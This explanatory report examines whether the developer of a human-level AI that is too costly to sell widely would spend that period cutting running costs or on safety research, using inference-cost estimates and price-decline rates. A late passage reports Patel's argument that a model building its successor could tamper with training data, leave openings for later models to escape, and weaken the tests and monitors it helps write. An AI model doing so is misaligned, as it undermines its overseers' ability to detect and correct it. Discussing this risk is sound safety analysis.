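# Would the developer of a costly human-level AI spend its time making the system cheaper or making it safer?

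## The question: an AI as able as a person but too expensive to sell widely

A human-level AI system is one that can do a given skilled job about as well as a competent person. Writers long assumed that once the developer had paid for research and training, each further copy would cost little to run, and the system would spread through the economy almost at once. Since late 2024, some writers have taken seriously the possibility that the first system able to do a job might cost more to run than a person now earns for doing it. In this report, "the window" is the period when a human-level system exists but costs too much to run to be sold widely.

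While the system is too expensive to sell widely, people could study it and prepare for its wider use. But the developer controls the system, employs most of the people who understand it, and could spend those months making it cheaper instead.

### Training and inference

A developer makes a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, by training it. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge amount of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and work through problems. Inference is running the finished model to do work. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes on risks to humanity's future, compared training to sending someone through school and university, and inference to the time that person then spends on the job, in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

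The developer pays to train a model once, however many customers it has, but pays for inference, or running the model, on every task. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the computer has to run the model again for each one, so ten times as much text costs roughly ten times as much. Newer "reasoning" models write out long workings before they answer, usually out of the user's sight, in which they try an approach, check it and go back. A developer can also have the model attempt the same problem many times and pick the best or most common answer. Both methods improve results but multiply the number of tokens, which raises the cost of each task.

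Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites estimates that ten times as much inference on a task can help as much as three to ten times as much computing in pre-training, though the gains often flatten out after a few tenfold increases. Unlike pre-training, the extra inference has to be repeated for every task. In the interview, Ord considered a transformative model that would need 10,000 times the pre-training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. If the developer got the same ability from inference instead, a system that might have cost a dollar an hour to run would cost something like $10,000 an hour.

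The developer could still afford to have its own researchers run such a system occasionally, even at a price too high for customers. Ord pointed out in the same conversation that even an enormous amount of inference, if done only once inside the company, can use much less computing than training did.

### The case for a window

Ord thinks that under the older approach of ever larger pre-training, human-level systems might well have cost much less than human labour from the start. The developer could have deployed them immediately at a large profit and used the money to buy more chips and run more copies, which would have earned still more. Heavy inference weakens that loop. Each tenfold increase in inference compute may raise the running cost by up to ten times, and the same chips support fewer copies. A hundredfold increase leaves one copy where there would have been a hundred. Ord concludes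 that human-level systems may even cost more than the equivalent human labour at first. Safety researchers could then examine them, and policymakers could watch them work, before they transformed society.

Ord told 80,000 Hours that if the system cost ten cents an hour, companies would try to move all kinds of jobs onto it, while at $10,000 an hour not much might happen at first. Even at a million dollars an hour, somebody might pay for a six-hour demonstration in front of the United Nations General Assembly, so that governments could try the system for themselves. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that anyone willing to pay could study today's expensive model as a preview of one that will be cheap in three or four years, and try to work out what motivates it. Ord agreed, and said he did not expect the system to stay expensive forever. He expected the price to fall in steps, each bringing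 in new groups of buyers. He also thought the price would stop falling at some point, possibly while the system was still too expensive for almost all tasks.

The argument holds only if the extra inference happens when customers use the system. A developer could instead run it during training. It would let a model think at great length, train a second model to give the same answers without the thinking (a step called distillation), and repeat. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned the game through many rounds of this process, and the final version played at roughly professional level even with its search switched off. If the process also worked for language models, human-level ability might arrive at a low running cost, with little or no period when it was too expensive to sell widely. Ord observed in October 2025 that no developer had yet made it work for language models, which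 is a reason for doubt but not proof that nobody will.

Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, had argued along similar lines in January 2025. OpenAI had just shown o3, a reasoning model, on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy and earlier models mostly failed. At its most expensive setting, o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle. Kidd compared this with a scenario from the writer Holden Karnofsky, in which whoever trains the first human-level AI uses the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. If the first such systems cost anything like o3, running that many copies would be unaffordable, so Kidd worried less about the scenario. He also noted that inference costs were falling about tenfold a year. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. At Kidd's rate, o3's cost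 would fall to that level in under three years, so his reason for worrying less would not hold for long.

The $3,000 figure is also somewhat suspect because it doesn't measure what OpenAI spent. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 at the expensive setting made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and used about 57 million tokens per puzzle. ARC Prize multiplies the tokens by a list price, which is what a developer charges customers per million tokens, but OpenAI had not yet published one for o3. The page now uses the price of a later product, o3-pro, at $80 per million tokens, which gives $4,560 a puzzle. Assuming a different price for the same run changes the estimate, and Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* gives a much higher one.

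A cheaper setting made six attempts at each puzzle, for about $26 at the same list price. It solved 75.7% of the puzzles, while the expensive setting solved 87.5% at more than 170 times the price. That made o3 about five times as expensive as a person at the lower score and about nine hundred times as expensive at the higher one. ARC Prize expected the price gap with humans to close fairly soon and told readers to plan for it.

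### The case against counting on it

A developer with rivals close behind has good reason to treat a high running cost as a problem to fix. At $10,000 an hour the system brings in very little money, and the company has already paid for the training. For the developer, each of Ord's descending steps brings in another group of paying customers, and a competitor who gets there first may keep them. On this view, the developer would put its best engineers and spare chips into cost reduction, the engineering and research that lower the cost of running a model at a given ability. Safety research, the work that makes models less likely to cause harm by their own conduct or through misuse, would get what was left over, or as much as the company needed to sell the system.

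In the interview where he described the window, Ord also said that he was very concerned about developers racing each other, and that there was evidence they would cut corners to win.

The two expectations are logically compatible. Ord claims that expensive systems *could* be open to study, and the claim about rivals is a forecast of what a company would do with that opportunity. People misunderstand each other here because they tend to confuse three questions.

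- Does a window open? That depends on how much inference a human-level system needs and on what the human worker earns.
- How long does it last? That depends on how fast running costs fall and whether they reach a floor above the wage.
- How does the developer use it? That depends on what the company wants, what its competitors are doing and what the law requires.

One can accept Ord's answer to the first question and still expect no benefit for safety, because a company could spend a two-year window entirely on making the system cheaper. The developer also partly controls the length of the window, since each cost reduction shortens it. The subject here is how the developer uses the window, and the other two questions matter because they determine how long it lasts.

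### What "human-level" means in late 2026

Both arguments date from a time when a human-level system was still mostly hypothetical. AI models now do many skilled tasks, though very unevenly. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, published its latest assessment in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report in their title that capabilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remain stronger at coding than at work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

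Cost is just as uneven across tasks. *Artificial Effort* (2026) ran language models on the sort of short task researchers pay people to do online. The two most accurate models got 82.5% right for less than 25 cents a task on average, a fraction of what a human participant would earn. For work like that, there is no period when AI is as able as a person but too expensive to sell widely.

The same AI model can be far cheaper than a person on one task and close to the human price on a longer one. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a METR chart to estimate what AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, cost for each hour of human software work they replace. The human engineer cost $120 an hour, and the cheapest agents cost 40 cents at their best. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes and about $120 on two-hour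 tasks, while o3 reached $350 at the limit of its ability. These dollar figures are probably too high. Ord warned that METR had only estimated the prices of the OpenAI models. He also divided the spending limit an agent needs to reach a given level by the length of a task at that level, but that limit has to cover some much longer tasks too. The models are also old by now.

In July 2026, METR compared human experts with AI agents at different budgets, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR (2026) estimated that the experts needed very roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement, then gave AI agents money to spend on the same problem. The best of them did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, with the crossover at no more than about $3,000. Beyond that, further spending on the agents brought smaller and smaller gains. This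 is not quite a window, because a window needs a system that can do the job at some price, and these agents seem to have been limited by a lack of ideas rather than a lack of money.

Companies' reports of their AI spending are a worse guide than either, because the relevant measure is the cost of one acceptable piece of work. In Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026), Bryan Catanzaro of the chipmaker Nvidia reported that computing cost his team far more than its employees did. Fortune (2026) cited a report that Uber had capped AI spending at $1,500 a month per employee. But a large bill may only mean that people use AI a great deal, including for things that nobody would have paid a person to do.

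A simple model in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) makes the comparison exact. Take a task that occupies a person for one hour at a wage *w*. The AI route needs computing that costs *C*, counting failed attempts, plus *v* hours of a person's time to review and correct the result. The firm gives the task to the AI when

*C* + *wv* ≤ *w*, or equivalently *C* ≤ (1 − *v*)*w*.

The break-even cost is the value of *C* at which the two sides are equal. With a wage of $120 and fifteen minutes of review, it is $90. If the review takes fifty minutes, it falls to $20, so a system can become too expensive without any change in the price of computing. Jobs in which mistakes are hard to spot therefore tend to have a lower break-even cost, even at the same wage.

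For these reasons, "human-level" works best as a judgement about one job at a time. In a footnote to his report, Ord likewise suggests asking whether the first systems to beat people at a particular job will cost more or less than the wages for that job. The window may then be long for one job and short or absent for another. A developer in late 2026 can be past the window for routine coding while no system can yet do a research director's job at any price.

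Predicting what the developer would do starts with estimating how long the system could do a given job but remain too expensive to sell widely, and what the company could do with it in the meantime. The forecast must also account for pressure from rivals, investors and the company's own safety promises. We can then check it against models that were costly at first, and consider which rules would move more of the effort towards safety.

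## Estimating how long the system would stay too expensive

The length of the window depends on what the system costs to run at first, what a person earns for the same job, and how fast the running cost falls. Let *C* be the starting cost of the job, *W* the human wage for it, and *r* the factor by which the cost falls each year. With *r* = 10, a job that costs $1,000 now will cost $100 in a year. After *t* years the cost is *C*/*r*ᵗ. The window closes when that equals *W*, which happens at

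*t* = ln(*C*/*W*) / ln(*r*) years.

Suppose the system at first costs 20 times the wage. The window then lasts about 33 months if costs fall threefold a year, 16 months if they fall tenfold and 10 months if they fall fortyfold. The table gives the length in months for other starting costs.

| Starting cost as a multiple of the wage | *r* = 3 | *r* = 10 | *r* = 30 | *r* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
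| 5 | 18 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 20 | 33 | 16 | 11 | 10 |
| 100 | 50 | 24 | 16 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 75 | 36 | 24 | 22 |

Very different starting costs give fairly similar estimates, because each further factor of ten adds only a year when *r* is 10. At $10,000 an hour, Ord's system would start out costing 83 times as much as an engineer paid $120 an hour. At that rate of decline, its cost would fall to the engineer's wage in just under two years.

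Strictly, *W* should be the break-even cost, which accounts for the time a person spends checking the work. In the earlier example, fifty minutes of review lowered the break-even cost to $20. Using that figure makes the gap six times as wide and, at *r* = 10, the window about nine months longer.

By the same formula, if the developer puts enough engineers on cost reduction to raise *r* from 10 to 30, the window shrinks from about 16 months to 11. Starting sales five months earlier could matter a great deal with a rival close behind, but it is a modest gain for tripling the yearly rate. A single threefold saving at any point before break-even, with *r* otherwise staying at 10, would shorten the window slightly more, by nearly six months.

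### Ways of making a model cheaper

One approach is to replace the model with a smaller one. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes the usual form of distillation, in which the best model writes out its reasoning on many problems and the developer trains a smaller model to imitate it. The smaller model has fewer parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so it needs less arithmetic per token. Epoch AI cautions that heavily distilled models seem more brittle. Below some size, a model probably can't do general work as an agent, however good the model it was trained to imitate.

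Sparse models, also known as mixtures of experts, reduce arithmetic without removing parameters. Designers divide the network into many sections and add a router that picks a few of them for each token, so a very large model uses only a fraction of its parameters at each step. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, compared sparse and ordinary models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the parameters and run them. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, the ordinary models levelled off at around 60% correct, and most of the best-value models above that score were sparse. The sparse models were often newer too, so other improvements may explain part of the difference. A developer usually chooses this design before training, so it is more useful for the next model than for one already trained.

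Training a model to reason in fewer tokens also saves money. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 could reach the same score with about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so Epoch AI estimates that the total cost fell by a factor of about three over those eight months.

Other methods keep the model's design and change how the company runs it. One is quantization, or lower-precision arithmetic, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16. The chip then has less data to move, but the model may become less accurate. The number of bits can't fall indefinitely, and in 2024 the investment firm a16z was already unsure how much further this method could go.

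Caching stores the model's work on text it has already processed, so an agent that rereads the same files at every step doesn't incur the full cost each time. Gundlach and colleagues found that cached tokens were about ten times cheaper than ordinary ones. Batching handles many requests together, which saves money because a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token, and one reading can serve many users. This works only when many requests arrive together, so a system with very few customers may benefit less from batching, and its cost per task may fall simply because sales grow.

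Newer chips lower all of these costs. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. These figures are totals, so they don't give the cost per task, but they suggest that newer chips are better suited to running agents than their arithmetic speed alone would indicate.

### What the developer has to do itself

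Chips improve regardless of what the developer decides, and it only has to buy them. Engineers at other organizations publish many of the methods for caching, batching and quantization, but the developer's staff still have to adapt them to its model. Distilling the model and training it to reason more briefly take more deliberate work, including training runs on chips that other projects could use.

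Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes. Competition among companies that host open-weight models keeps profit margins thin, so falling prices for these models should mostly reflect technical progress. The price of achieving a given score on GPQA Diamond with these models fell about 4.6-fold a year. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1.4, and the remaining factor of about 3 came from algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data, distillation and sparse design.

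If the developer relied on hardware alone, a twentyfold gap would take more than eight years to close. The research firm Gartner (2026) forecasts that the cost of running a model with a trillion parameters will fall by over 90% between 2025 and 2030, or roughly 1.6-fold a year, which would close the gap in about six and a half years. That forecast holds the size of the model fixed. Other measurements show a faster decline, most of which comes from getting the same ability out of a smaller model or fewer tokens.

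The developer therefore has a lot of influence over its own costs, but it can't prolong the period when human-level AI is too expensive just by declining to reduce them, because other companies are doing the same research. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of overall ability. An open-weight model that catches up might need just as much inference at first, but once its parameters are public, anyone with the chips and the skill can start making it cheaper.

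### Using the expensive system to train a cheaper one

Even if a human-level system is expensive to run, the developer can use its answers to train a new model. AlphaGo Zero was trained through the same cycle. In the first step, called amplification, the system uses a lot of computation at inference to produce better answers. The developer can then keep only the answers that pass a check, such as a set of software tests or a program that verifies proofs. In the next step, called distillation, a new model is trained to give those answers with little or no intermediate reasoning. Each round of amplification therefore starts with a more capable model than the last.

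At the end of training, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search. Without search, it took less compute to run, but its rating was 3,055, when the best human players were in the low 3,000s. A distilled language model could likewise fail at a job that its teacher could do, and that job would then still require the more expensive model.

The developer can afford the teaching because it pays for it only once. Suppose the system costs $2,400 to do a task that an engineer paid $120 an hour could do in an hour. At that price, 100,000 worked examples would cost $240 million. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so a large developer could pay for the examples long before it could find many customers willing to pay $2,400 for an hour's worth of an engineer's work.

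Developers routinely do a single round of distillation. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen a language model improve over many rounds, each building on the last, but one good round would be enough to shorten the window considerably. Distillation should work best where a computer can check the answers, as in coding and mathematics. In management or legal advice, the developer has no easy way to tell which of the expensive system's answers are worth copying, so the window for those jobs may well last longer.

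### How fast the price of a given ability has fallen

In 2025, Epoch AI made an early and much-cited measurement of *r*. Its researchers used six benchmarks to track the price per million tokens of models that could match an earlier model's score. The price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score. For models that matched GPT-4's score on PhD-level science questions, it fell by a factor of 40 per year. The steepest falls all came in the most recent year, and Epoch AI was unsure that they would last.

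That method tracks the price of a token and ignores how many tokens a model uses. A reasoning model with cheap tokens looks cheap to run even if it generates fifty times as many of them. Epoch AI acknowledged this problem in 2026 and estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year.

Gundlach and colleagues got the same range by pricing the whole test. They collected old token prices from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used. Then they fitted the equation

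ln(price) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ · logit(score) + *β*₂ · time,

where the logit is ln(score/(1 − score)), a way of stretching out scores near 0% and 100%. Since the equation holds the score fixed, *β*₂ gives the trend in price for a given ability, and *r* is exp(−*β*₂). Their main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

Between April 2024 and November 2025, *r*, the factor by which prices fell each year, was an estimated 5.3 on GPQA Diamond (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7 on competition mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software faults, is the closest of the three to a paid job. Its estimate was 4.7, but that rests on 13 data points and the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the cost of that work may not have fallen at all. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores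 and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

The newest measurement shows a slightly faster decline. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, found that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The figure is based on the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill (Roodman and Bye 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

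In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) picks out a much steeper case from the same work. In January 2025, o3 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, and in mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004. That is a 725-fold fall in under 18 months, or at least 80-fold a year. At that rate, a twentyfold gap would close in about eight months. This case is a poor basis for a forecast, because the average fall across the five benchmarks was much smaller.

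The cost of solving ARC-AGI puzzles also fell quickly from the $26 per puzzle that ARC Prize reported for o3's cheaper setting. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, GPT-5 later solved 65.7% at 51 cents per puzzle, and xAI's Grok 4 solved about 68% at around a dollar. Both costs are well below the roughly $5 per puzzle that people had been paid. Both models scored lower than o3, however, so the drop in cost isn't a clean measure of *r*.

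At the slow end, Du (2026) estimated in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. At those rates, a system that starts at 20 times the wage would stay too expensive for roughly five to seven years. But Du measured token prices within each part of the market, so these rates leave out the benefit to buyers of getting a better model at the same price.

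For a new human-level system, a range of 5 to 13 for *r* seems reasonable. If the system starts out costing 20 times the wage, the window would then last 14 to 22 months. The rapid falls in cost at the highest scores suggest a window nearer 14 months. But Epoch AI points out that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the cost of reliable work in a real job has probably fallen more slowly than the cost of a test score.

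### The best performance is getting more expensive

These figures track the cost of a fixed level of ability over time. The cost of the best performance available has risen. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-setting model on their three benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. The two trends are compatible. If inference gets ten times cheaper but the next small improvement takes a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

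They also checked how much of the improvement in scores came from spending more. On GPQA Diamond, holding the cost of the test constant cut the yearly improvement among the best-value models by about half. The effect was smaller on the other two benchmarks. Agents also raise costs. Gartner estimates that an agent uses 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot.

*C* therefore depends on when the system arrives and how its developer built it. Suppose the cost of the best performance triples each year for two more years before some system can do a particular job. The starting cost would then be nine times the estimate based on today's trend-setting models, which would lengthen the window by more than eleven months at *r* = 10. Rising costs also mean that new windows can keep opening. While one job is becoming cheap to automate, the newest model may be just able to do a harder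 one at a very high price.

For some jobs, the period when the system is too expensive hasn't begun, because no model can do the work yet and so there is no *C* to put in the formula. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own research work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

Nearly all of these measurements use prices, but the developer's choice depends on its costs. Competition can lower prices by squeezing profits, even if the model costs the same to run. Gundlach and colleagues suspect this happened with closed models that scored between 40% and 60% on GPQA Diamond, whose prices dropped suddenly while open-weight prices did not. Costs can also fall further than prices do. Gartner expects developers to keep part of their savings instead of passing them on to business customers.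 A developer that had quietly made its system cheap to run could keep charging a high price, and outsiders would think the system was still too expensive.

The figures also don't describe what a typical customer pays. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that Epoch AI's report covers the cost of a set level of performance, not average prices. A company that always buys the newest model may see its bill rise every year.

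The formula also treats *r* as constant. In practice, costs drop in steps when a new model or a new generation of chips arrives, so a window estimated at 16 months might close after 12 or 20. If distillation and quantization reach their limits while the system still costs more than the wage, the window won't close until somebody finds another way to cut costs.

The window's length also differs between jobs. Suppose two jobs each cost $2,400 an hour to automate, but one is done by a specialist who charges $400 an hour and the other by a clerk who earns $25. At *r* = 10, the system matches the specialist's rate after about nine months and the clerk's after nearly two years, so the developer will probably sell to the specialist's employer first.

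Some buyers won't wait for break-even, because urgent or unusually valuable work can be worth several times the normal wage. Epoch AI imagines an AI that can perfectly copy the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. If costs fell tenfold a year, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Most customers would wait, but a bank that needed the copy this week and couldn't find a person to build it in time might pay the $50,000.

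That means the first sales come well before the window ends. If the system starts at 20 times the wage and some customers will pay five times the wage, the developer can sell to them once the cost has fallen fourfold. At *r* = 10 that takes about seven months. For the remaining eight or nine months of the window, the system is still too expensive for most employers, but the developer has customers and can earn more by making the system cheaper.

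## Comparing what the developer could do with the system in the meantime

While the system is too expensive to sell widely, the developer has four main uses for it and for the chips it runs on.

| Use | What it mostly needs | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Many test runs of the system, and people who can interpret them | Fewer accidents and a stronger case for selling the system |
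| Cost reduction | Engineers who know chips and inference software, plus training runs for distillation | More customers, and more copies for its own use |
| Capability research | Large training runs and many smaller experiments | A more able next model, perhaps before its rivals |
| Early sales | Chips for inference, plus misuse safeguards | Some revenue now and experience of real use |

Capability research makes the next model more capable. Misuse safeguards are the classifiers, monitoring and access limits that stop users from doing harm with a model.

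### The case that scarcity favours safety

In the earlier example, the system costs $2,400 to do an hour of work that an engineer does for $120, so very few employers would buy it. Testing the system for three months before selling it would therefore lose the developer few sales. If the system cost $12 instead, the same delay would mean turning away customers across the economy, and the developer would be much more tempted to skip the tests.

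The high price also means safety researchers don't have to compete with millions of users for the system's time. Because the system can do skilled work, it can do some of the research itself, such as writing tests or reading more records of other models' behaviour than people could.

Studying the system would cost a large developer very little compared with what it already spends on compute. Ten thousand hours of the system's work would cost $24 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If both figures are right, the 10,000 hours would take about 0.05% of that budget.

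### What waiting costs

Sales at a high price may be larger than this argument assumes, though the evidence from existing products is mixed. The programmer Simon Willison thought July 2026 spending by companies that use Ramp's payment cards supported the idea that Fable's price had made it one of Anthropic's less popular models. But TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* reports that Anthropic earned more that month than any competitor on Vercel's gateway, a service for switching between models, even though its tokens cost more. A high price can drive away many buyers and still bring in a lot of money from the rest. Neither case involves a price of 20 times the human wage, which would leave far fewer buyers.

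The bigger cost of waiting is the loss of later sales, and low revenue today doesn't reduce it. Suppose the system's costs would fall tenfold a year if the developer's engineers worked on little else, but only fivefold if it moved some of its people and chips to safety. A system that starts at 20 times the human wage would then take 22 months to match that wage instead of 16. The developer would lose six months of sales to ordinary employers, and a rival might make those sales instead.

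The argument therefore supports postponing the launch, but it is a weak reason to slow down cost reduction. The developer loses little by launching later if its engineers keep making the system cheaper in the meantime. If it slowed them down, it would bear the full loss from reaching the mass market later. A company that accepted the whole argument might test the system thoroughly before its first sale and still put most of its effort into cost reduction.

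### Customers compete for the chips

The system may have few buyers at $2,400 an hour, but the chips it runs on are in high demand. In its registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic describes its compute as a single pool that it can direct to research, model development, customers or internal use. It also says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Running the expensive system for an hour therefore means giving up what a cheaper model could have earned on the same chips.

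According to Epoch AI's figures from May 2026, the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30% that year, and Anthropic had agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent computing. A developer in that position doesn't have spare chips for safety researchers, though it might if it misjudged its needs. Anthropic warns in a filing that it could end up with leased infrastructure poorly suited to its needs, and lending a safety team chips that are bad at serving customers would sacrifice less revenue.

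### The system as a safety researcher

AI systems already do a good deal of research at the companies that develop them. Anthropic published figures in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude was leading about 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that the model does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work was fully autonomous. The exact percentage deserves some caution because Anthropic had Claude grade how automated each kind of task was.

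During the window, though, research by the system is by definition expensive. One per cent of OpenAI's planned compute spending is $500 million. At $2,400 an hour, that buys about 208,000 hours of the system's work, roughly what 100 people do in a year. The same money would pay about 2,000 people for a year at $120 an hour. The developer would therefore do better to hire people for most safety work and use the system where skilled people are scarce or where the company needs a lot of work done in a week.

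So studying the system is cheap and using it as a workforce is not. The opportunity-cost argument tends to run the two together.

Deciding what to test is also a large part of a safety researcher's job, and current models did it poorly in METR's trial. Safety results can be hard to check, too. If a model produces an argument that its successor will behave well, people may not be able to tell whether the argument is sound or merely convincing.

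Many safety researchers are nevertheless counting on this kind of help. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gave no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than any person. These researchers hope AI systems will solve this problem during the period of very rapid progress. If that is the plan, the window is valuable because it gives people time to check whether the system's safety work is any good before they depend on it.

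### The same argument favours capability research

Nearly every reason to use the system for safety research is also a reason to use it for capability research. The system has idle time, it can do skilled work, and the developer gives up few sales by keeping it in-house. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes delegating a growing share of AI development to its own systems, which speeds up the work.

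Capability research also suits the system better. Its results are often easy to score, because researchers can measure whether a program runs faster or a model passes more tests. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR believed that much of the speed-up came from AI's own help. During the assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. It adds that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret what they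 saw.

Once AI helps with research, the developer also has a reason to give that research more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which

software progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *R*^0.45,

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *R* is the compute for research and development. If AI doubles *L* while *R* stays the same, progress speeds up by 46%. An extra chip also becomes 46% more useful, because there are now more ideas to test on it. The usefulness of another chip falls back to its old level only when the company has doubled *R* too. A profit-seeking developer would therefore add research compute roughly in proportion to the help it gets from AI. Once Tadepalli allows for this, the share of Anthropic's acceleration that is due to AI falls from METR's 80% to less than half.

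Safety research could benefit in the same way, since it also combines ideas with experiments. But the developer keeps most of the commercial gain from a better model, while much of the gain from a safer one goes to the rest of the world. A high running cost shifts the system's time from customers to the developer's own projects, but the developer still has to choose among them. If it divides that time the way it now divides research compute, safety will get a small share.

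Capability research and cost reduction also overlap. *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a podcast digest, summarises an interview with Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, who described new models as much more capable and about three times cheaper to serve. If the next model will be cheaper anyway, the developer may prefer to build it rather than spend a year making the current one affordable.

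### When the developer would rather not sell

So far, we have assumed that the developer wants to sell the system and that only the cost prevents it. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the leading developers to lose interest in releasing their best models, because release will cost them more and benefit them less.

Before a release, the company has to build classifiers and interfaces, arrange secure access through cloud providers, and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model for tasks that customers want but its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. This work takes effort away from building the next model. Patel adds that releases may become very unpopular once each new model threatens another group of jobs, and that developers may fear a government reaction they could avoid by using the model privately.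 A company that thinks it is close to superintelligence also expects to earn far more by getting there first than by selling a little more of what it has now.

The gap between private and public models would then grow because developers would hold models back for longer. If progress were also speeding up, even the same three-month delay would leave public models further behind.

On Patel's argument, a developer that doesn't intend to sell the system has less reason to hurry its price down to the wage. But it would still want to make the system cheaper so that it could run more copies as researchers, and those copies would probably do capability research. The public would also lose much of what Ord hoped to gain from the window. Nobody outside the company could rent the system for a demonstration at any price, and the company might keep it private even after it became cheap.

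Patel disputes that private use is the cautious option. He argues that if the safeguards are too weak to let the public use a model, they are certainly too weak to let the model build its successor, because it could then tamper with training data and leave openings for later models to escape. The same worry applies to automated safety research, since a system that helps write the tests and monitors for the next model has an unusually good opportunity to weaken them.

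Patel's forecast is weakest on how a developer that withheld its best models would fund itself. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and developers use growth like that to pay for more chips. A company that withheld its best models would have to earn its revenue from older ones, and open-weight competitors have recently been only about four months behind. Holding back makes most sense for a developer that has a long lead or expects to reach its goal before it needs much more money.

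### How far cost reduction and safety compete

Cheaper inference helps safety research directly, because rare faults take many runs to find. Suppose a system does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. To have a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once, researchers need *n* runs, where

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ = 0.95,

which gives *n* of about 30,000. At $2,400 a run, the search costs $72 million. At $120, it costs $3.6 million, and the safety team can afford to repeat it for many kinds of fault and again after each attempted repair.

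Monitoring gets cheaper too. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August 2026. A system that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000 of them. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and the 50 or so most urgent go to human reviewers. If each closer look cost $24 in inference, the weekly total would be $2.4 million. If costs fell tenfold, the company could run the same checks for $240,000 or use a more capable model.

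There are at least three complications. Cheaper systems do more work, so the total monitoring bill may not fall. A distilled model may not share the faults or the good behaviour of the model it learned from, so the developer has to repeat many of the tests. Training the system to reason in fewer tokens saves money, but it may leave less written reasoning for a monitor to read.

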